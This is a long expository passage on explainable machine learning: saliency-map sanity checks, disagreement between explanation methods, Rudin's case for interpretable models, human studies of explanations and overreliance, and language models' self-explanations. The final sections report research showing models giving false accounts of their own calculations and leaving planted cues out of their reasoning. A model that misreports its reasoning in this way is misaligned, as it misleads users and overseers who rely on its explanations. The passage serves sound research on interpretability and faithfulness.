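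Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals once the researchers took into account which pixels counted for and against the label, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after they randomised many layers. The outline remains because the method in effect multiplies the gradient by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit shows through. The maps that failed looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

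These results showed that looking at a map is not a reliable way to judge it. They are weaker evidence about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. If the only object in a photograph is the one that determines the label, a good map and an edge detector will highlight the same thing. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing doesn't prove much either. A method that scrambled the image according to the network's weights would explain nothing, but it would pass because its output would change whenever the weights did.

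### When methods disagree

Different methods may give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. Most described disagreement as methods naming different top inputs, ranking them differently, or differing on whether an input counted for or against the result. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers that different methods assigned to inputs.

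The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

On records of criminal defendants, with seven inputs and k = 5, this measure was fairly high, but it could not fall below 0.6 because any two sets of five inputs out of seven share at least three. Ranking was a harder test, and for a neural network on the same data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on both the identity and the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,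 compared pixel by pixel, had almost no correlation (0.001).

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient of 10 and a Shapley value of 5 are both correct for the same model. But a user has to know what each method measures to choose between them, and Krishna and colleagues' second study suggests that many users choose on other grounds. They showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

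Choosing an explanation method by intuition is the most worrying of these habits. If a model relies on race and one method shows this but another doesn't, a user who finds the result implausible may pick the method that doesn't show it.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving the problem. In the paper's summary, these 12 people are the 86% who relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. Only two people proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but nothing in the study suggests that a better procedure was in common use.

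*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed making agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. This would avoid some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. SHAP gives 5 and 5 to all three models in the table above, and a second method that did the same would not help distinguish the models.

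### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate, simpler model offered as an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong about the model 10% of the time, a person facing a prison sentence can't tell whether it is wrong about her case. TREPAN's tree for promoters was wrong about its model more often than that.

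She also objected that explanations can leave out most of what matters. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly alike.

Rudin's argument depends on interpretable models being nearly as accurate as black boxes, and she thinks they usually are for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

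Krishna and colleagues' experiments happen to support her on accuracy. They trained a logistic regression, a kind of linear model, alongside a neural network. Both models correctly reproduced COMPAS's own risk categories for 84% of the defendants. On German loan applications, the logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the network 70%. The difference amounts to only eight of the 200 test applications, but the network clearly had no accuracy advantage to justify its added complexity.

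One reply to Rudin is that her argument doesn't apply to every kind of data. Craven and Shavlik's networks beat ordinary decision trees on all four of their tasks, by more than 13 percentage points on heart disease. But TREPAN's tree closed most of that gap, so a hospital could have used the tree itself, and its explanations would have been exact. Her argument is harder to apply to photographs and text. A single pixel has no meaning on which to base a rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of the best classifiers were not interpretable.

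Another reply is that her first argument applies only to explanations that approximate the model. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals are limited claims about the model's output, and they can be exactly true.

Interpretable models can also give people false confidence. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgic-Hlaca and others in which models became slightly more racially biased and less accurate when they mainly used inputs people considered fair. Reading the list of inputs would not have revealed the bias, which came from how those inputs related to race in the data. Even with an interpretable model, someone still has to choose what to tell the person affected, as with the ten-part loan score.

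For loan and bail decisions, her proposal seems like the right standard for every black box. The institution should have to show that a simpler model does worse. The proposal is much less useful to someone who has to explain what a network detects in an X-ray.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA, which funds research for the American military, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Martens and colleagues write that researchers generally credit it with the abbreviation XAI. The programme aimed to develop models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and to enable users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. DARPA paid for new techniques and for psychological research on explanation, and had its teams test their systems on people.

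The programme's managers and their colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). They concluded that no single solution existed, since different users need different explanations. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The review is not independent, but its findings are modest enough to be credible.

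### The methods in 2025

By 2025 researchers were still using these methods and finding the same faults. Computing exact Shapley values means considering every subset of the inputs. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, which is manageable, but 20 inputs have over a million, so programs usually estimate the values from a random sample. Martens and colleagues warn that running the program twice with different random seeds can produce different lists of important inputs for the same credit applicant. They also imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of her 100 most important factors, when an extra $200 of income alone would have changed the result. Their position paper uses invented credit examples, so it shows how these methods can fail but not how often.

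The weight test has become a routine check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and finds that they change greatly when the classifier's weights are randomized. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The test cannot establish this, because it shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

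TREPAN's approach is also still used. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies it to classifiers built on the language model BERT to study gender bias. Its algorithm, TREPAC, has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that, with a chosen probability, the tree will disagree with the classifier on no more than a chosen share of cases like those it learned from. Craven and Shavlik could only measure that share after building the tree. The guarantee covers only the tree's answers, so a tree that never mentions gender could satisfy it by testing for something that usually accompanies gender in the data.

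## Measuring whether explanations help people

TREPAC's guarantee covers how often a tree agrees with its classifier. Only experiments with people can show whether someone who reads the tree can predict the classifier's outputs or make better decisions with it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers' evaluations largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher might declare a type of model, such as a rule list, interpretable and then present a better way to build one, without checking that anyone could follow the result.

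### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write. This kind of evaluation measures what the developer cares about, but experts' time is expensive, and a display that helps doctors may not help loan officers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing models, reports that researchers in that field rarely evaluate at this level because it is slow and tied to one application.

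Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often non-experts, a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output. Researchers can recruit more participants for less money and study one factor at a time, such as time pressure. But the simplified task may omit whatever makes the real one hard.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without testing the explanation on people. Craven and Shavlik used such a measure when they limited TREPAN's trees to 15 tests. These measures take almost no computation, but a measure is informative only if someone has shown that it corresponds to what people understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate for types of model that have already passed experiments with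 people, though they also allow it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical.

An application-grounded study of the letter to the refused loan applicant would follow real applicants and record whether those who received one version did better when they reapplied than those who received another. A human-grounded study would give volunteers the letter and ask which of two altered applications the program would approve. A functionally grounded study would count the reasons in the letter.

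Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to find out which simple tests predict the results of more demanding ones. They imagined a large matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the matrix might show that two very different jobs need similar explanations. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts both require a quick decision about one case. But filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

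### How to run a simulatability test

Most of the human-grounded tests in this section measure simulatability. In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and works out what must change to produce a different output.

The forward test has an obvious flaw, which is that the explanation may contain the answer. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who reads that a review is 93% likely to be positive can predict "positive" without understanding anything about the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies had used the same cases for the explanations and the test. They kept the two apart:

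1. The participant studies 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. She predicts the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new cases.
3. She studies the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicts the outputs for the cases in step 2 a second time.

The change in her accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. By step 4 she has had a second look at everything, so part of any improvement could come from practice. The practice effect was probably small, since average accuracy fell in several conditions.

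Participants can also do well by ignoring the model and answering the question themselves. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified film reviews correctly about 81% of the time, so someone who judged every review correctly would have predicted the model's output equally often. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases on which the model was wrong half the time, which reduces that person's score to 50%. They also required a prediction for every case, because a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs could otherwise look good if participants skipped the rest.

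For the counterfactual test, they showed participants an altered input and asked for the model's new output. Half of the alterations changed it.

### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from 39 tests. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

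- LIME's list of weighted inputs.
- Anchor's rule, which picks out a few features that nearly always produce the same output when they are present.
- A prototype, which is a similar example that the model has learned to compare new cases with.
- A "decision boundary" explanation, which lists small edits that would reverse the output.
- A composite of the other four.

Without explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after they saw explanations. The first two columns divide the responses by subject, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

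| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance: the one for LIME on incomes and the one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one in 20 would pass by chance, so this is modest evidence for either method. The other 18 results aren't good evidence that the explanations were useless, because the margins of error were large. The margin for LIME on incomes was almost 9 points either way, and several others were wider.

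In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, which doesn't help people predict the rating of a review without that word. LIME listed the three words that changed, but gave them weights too small to suggest that the rating would change. After seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's new rating in only 7 of 13 responses.

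Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For incomes, the composite averaged 5.1 and LIME 5.4, although LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the composite raised it by only 0.3. For reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that each extra rating point went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may therefore be modestly linked to accuracy, but they give developers little basis for choosing between methods.

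Researchers have since run simulation tests on the explanations language models write about themselves, for example in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

### Apartment prices and a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether being able to predict a model helps people notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. For some participants, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

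Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose the apartments so that the two models' predictions nearly always matched. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the experiment presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the predictions more closely would have improved participants' estimates, which were less accurate than the model's.

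The researchers then tried apartments that the model was bound to get wrong. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, it therefore predicted

$$2 \times \$350{,}000 = \$700{,}000$$

more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the weights had everything they needed to spot this. Yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

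Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the weights did worse again, but the effect largely disappeared when they also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

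These results complicate Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models for important decisions. The two-feature model was about as interpretable as a model can be, its explanation was exact, and people could predict its output, but seeing how it worked made them worse at catching its mistakes. However, the researchers found the flaw by reading the weights, and used it to design the test apartments. They had a reason to look for flaws and as much time as they needed, while the participants were laypeople paid between $1 and $2.50 to work through a series of apartments. If the result carries over to banks, an auditor who studies a model's weights before anyone uses it may catch more mistakes than loan officers who see the weights beside every application.

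### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of how well they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked participants to rate their understanding of 48 items, including zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, and reported less understanding afterward than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

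A user who rates an AI's explanation right after reading it may overestimate how well they understood it, much as people overestimate how well they understand a zipper until they try to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil didn't test explanations of AI, but their result is a good reason to have users do something with an explanation before asking whether they understood it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, since people may believe they know whatever they can look up.

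An explanation may make people feel informed even if it has no content. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library's photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted this for a diet app. Thirty people used a mock-up to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that mentioned calories and nutritional values, and ten saw "placebic" ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

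| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were tiny, and every participant had a background in IT. The placebic explanations also had some content. One was that the algorithm had calculated that the recommended meal would give the best result. The appeal to the algorithm's calculation is hollow, but the promised result is a reason to choose the salad. Still, Eiband and colleagues sensibly conclude that later studies should compare a real explanation with a placebic one as well as with none. Without that comparison, better attitudes like those of Ye and Johnson's auditors are weak evidence that the content of an explanation mattered.

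Explanations also affect how accurate people think a system is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who used an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen its results. A developer could exploit the same tendency to make a system seem better than it is. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations concealed the bias as when they revealed it.

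Despite such findings, questionnaires remain common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, cites an earlier review in which questions to users mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust.

### Predicting the AI and making a decision

An unhelpful explanation is less likely to pass a simulation test than a questionnaire, but simulation tests direct the participant's attention to the AI. A doctor at work is thinking about her patient and may barely glance at the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people focused on the AI with people focused on their own task, using the same 24 photographs of meals for both.

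In the first experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would decide that fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. They were told the true fat content, so the task tested only their understanding of the AI. In the second, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw it without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

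Each participant who received explanations saw four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and in another it listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
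|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Pictures (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Pictures (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Accuracy with pictures when the AI was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with lists when the AI was wrong | 41% | 48% |

A developer who ran only the first experiment would have concluded that people preferred the pictures and that the two kinds of explanation were equally informative. In the second experiment, people preferred the lists but made more mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

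They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the pictures, as most people had when predicting the AI. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, asking people to think aloud can change what a study measures.

Despite these experiments' results, simulation tests can still be useful when people need to predict a system, such as when a loan applicant wants to know how a lender will treat her next application. But a developer who wants to help people make decisions has to test the decisions they make with the explanations.

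### Whether the pair beats the AI

If an AI is more accurate than its user, including her improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. There may be other reasons to include her, such as having someone responsible for the decision. Buçinca and colleagues report mounting evidence that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone.

In one experiment, people answered 46% of questions correctly without the AI and 68% with its recommendations. Adding explanations raised this to 74%. But the AI was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have done slightly better than people who saw the explanations.

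The reason is that participants also rejected good advice. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and w her accuracy when it is wrong. Together they beat the AI if

$$a r + (1 - a) w > a, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{a(1 - r)}{1 - a}$$

With the pictures, people were right 78% of the time when the AI was right. Since a is 0.75, they had to be right more than

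$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.22}{0.25} = 0.66$$

of the time when it was wrong. They managed 63%, which is close. With the ingredient lists they needed 57% and managed 48%.

The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for explanations to improve people's overall accuracy. When the AI is right 75% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy that people lose on the cases it gets right cancels a three-point gain on the cases it gets wrong. At 95%, it cancels a 19-point gain. An explanation that makes users slightly more sceptical of every answer would therefore do more harm than good with a very accurate system, even if it helped them catch some errors.

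The meal experiment gave people little chance to outperform the AI, though. On a yes-or-no question, 46% is no better than guessing, so they had almost no knowledge of their own to contribute, whereas a doctor who has examined a patient knows things that the program doesn't. But the apartment experiments, where people could do part of the task, support the same conclusion. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model beat those without one, but would have done better still on average by copying its predictions. The order was reversed on the unusual one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, where people without a model came closest to the real sale price, people with a model did worse, and the model alone did worst.

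### When checking is worth the effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance on AI to people avoiding mental effort when they can, which accepting the AI's recommendation lets them do. This suggests that an explanation reduces overreliance when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

Suppose an AI is wrong with probability p, and each error that gets through costs the user L minutes of later work. Doing the task herself takes t minutes. Reading the explanation takes c minutes and reveals a share d of the errors, after which she has to do the task herself. If she accepts everything, errors cost her pL minutes on average. If she checks everything, the average cost is

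$$c + p\,[\,d t + (1 - d) L\,]$$

Checking is therefore worthwhile if

$$c < p\, d\, (L - t)$$

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, an error wastes 60 minutes, doing the task without the AI takes 20, and the explanation reveals 80% of errors. Reading the explanation then saves time on average only if it takes less than 0.1 × 0.8 × (60 − 20) = 3.2 minutes. A user can compare four pictures at a glance, well within that limit. A list of 100 weighted inputs probably takes too long to read, and it will reveal fewer errors too. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 19 seconds. A user could reasonably stop reading the explanations then, but she will miss the errors that remain.

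The model doesn't account for the fact that errors often harm people other than the user. If a wrong refusal harms the applicant rather than the loan officer, the officer has even less reason to check. The model also assumes that users know how often the AI is wrong. But it fits the finding in DARPA's review that the effort of reading explanations could cancel their benefit.

The results on meals fit less well. Participants who predicted the AI's decisions found the ingredient lists more demanding than the pictures, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making their own decisions gave up on the lists and trusted the AI instead. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results and did not measure reading time. Many of the people who thought aloud said that errors were easier to identify from the pictures, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw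 pictures.

A different remedy is to make users think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer first. Participants in the third apartment experiment also had to answer first, and the harm from showing them the model's weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest that professionals record their own prediction before they consult a model. But users then have to do the task themselves every time, so the AI saves them much less work than it was supposed to.

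## Language models that explain themselves in words, 2018 to 2026

Most of the explanations in those experiments were weights, rules or pictures, which users had to interpret. A language model, a neural network that continues a piece of text, can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. These are much easier to read and also easier to believe, but nothing in how the model produces them ensures that they describe how it computed the answer.

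### Learning from reasons that people wrote

An early way to get such explanations was to train a network on ones written by people. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid 6,325 online workers to explain the labels in a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label marks whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained the label "contradiction" by writing that holding a stick means using one's hands.

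The researchers then compared two designs. In the first, a network chooses a label and then writes an explanation for it. In the second, one network writes an explanation, and another reads only that explanation and chooses the label.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

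The figures for explanations come from grading the first 100 test pairs by hand. They make explaining first look somewhat more beneficial than it is, because the researchers selected the label-first version based on its labels and the other two based on their explanations.

A more important advantage of explaining first is that the label cannot depend on anything the explanation leaves out. But this holds only for the second network, which predicts the label from the explanation. Nobody knows what led the first network to write its explanation, and it could in effect select a label first and then write in a style that reveals it. When Camburu and colleagues tested how much an explanation reveals, a network that read only the explanation recovered the label 96.8% of the time.

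### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Later language models were much larger and could explain an answer without a dataset of reasons collected for that purpose. When asked to think step by step, a model writes intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought by default.

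If the user instead asks for an explanation after the model has answered, the explanation cannot have affected the answer. This makes it post-hoc, even though the same model wrote both.

A model that writes its reasoning before its answer may not use that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the model's answer may be fixed before it writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. An explanation written after the answer can still be accurate, since the model might describe its calculation correctly. In at least one case, though, researchers looked inside a model and found that its explanation didn't match its calculation.

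### How a model added 36 and 59

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, it answers 95. When asked how it got that, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model had used a different method.

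They first built a "replacement model" that approximates the original. It swaps many of the network's units for a set of 30 million "features", which more often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced 95, and found two routes running in parallel:

- A rough route estimated the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" led to one for a sum near 92.
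- An exact route handled only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a sum that ends in 5, like an entry in a memorised table.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route carries a 1.

The researchers tested whether the features affected the real model's output by altering them. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model completed the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the model wrote 1998.

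The model's account is a good justification, because carrying the 1 does give 95, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them separately, by having its weights adjusted until the answers were right. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of the same problem in text generators that learn from human explanations.

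A user who believed the account would be wrong only about how the model reached its answer. She would still predict its answers to other sums very well, since both methods give the right total.

This example covers one sum in one model. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. The example therefore shows that a model can give a fluent but false account of its own calculation, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

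### Planting a cue

Most researchers can't trace a model's calculation in this way, but they can add something to the prompt that is likely to influence the answer and check whether the model reports it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the change, and an accurate explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of cue.

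Young tested the same six kinds of cue on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. One kind, which only reordered the options, rarely worked. The other five added text to the question and made the models switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning in each of these cases and judged whether it showed that the answer depended on the cue. It judged that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict its rate.

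Young scored the same cases a second way. A program searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and counted any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three other language models judged the cases with no match.

| The cue | Sonnet's judgement | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
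| Data tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Based on Sonnet's judgments, Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure least and rule-breaking most. But by the phrase search, they acknowledge the professor's opinion most. This is probably because a model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then say it reached the same answer independently. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet may not.

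Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues 39% of the time, while Young reported 74.8%. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed between the studies. A single rate from a cue test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

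What a user learns also depends on whether she sees the chain of thought or only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the instructions called for exactly one answer, so the models left out their reasons.

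Even a perfect score on this test would show only that a model reports one kind of influence, and the rest of its reasoning could still be fictional. A low score can also be misleading, because a model that is unsure of a question may switch to the wrong answer by chance, in which case it is right not to mention the cue.

### Whether silence about a cue is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short account of a large calculation leaves things out, and the cue may be one of them. They ran cue tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed them. They then looked for signs that the failing texts were still connected to the models' answers.

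One sign came from sampling many responses to the same question. If n of the responses switch to the wrong answer and c of those mention the cue, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen switched responses mentions it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This probability reached almost 0.9 for the model Gemma-3-4b when the cue was the professor and k was 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the model's reasoning used the cue all along but often didn't mention it.

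But the figure would also be high if the model mentioned the professor only occasionally. If each response has a 15% chance of doing so, then among 16 responses the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - 0.85^{16} \approx 0.93$$

A user normally reads one response, and 85% of the time it would not mention the professor. With two other cues, the probability of a mention barely rose as k increased. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance would have produced similar growth for every cue. But if the models almost never mentioned those two cues, chance would have produced little growth for them, because a probability close to zero stays low even over 16 attempts.

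Their other evidence is better. They took the reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a cue, without mentioning it, and gave it back to the model along with the original question, which had no cue. They then measured how much the probability of the wrong answer rose:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

x is the original question, c is the reasoning the model writes for it, c_h is the reasoning it writes when the cue is present, and p is the probability it gives to the answer the cue points to. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning helped to produce the wrong answer.

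This supports their claim that such reasoning can be part of the process that produces the answer. But someone who relies on the reasoning can still be misled. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a slanted argument, and the argument then leads it to the wrong answer. The reader sees the argument, but not that the professor's opinion influenced it, which would have made her doubt the answer.

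### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

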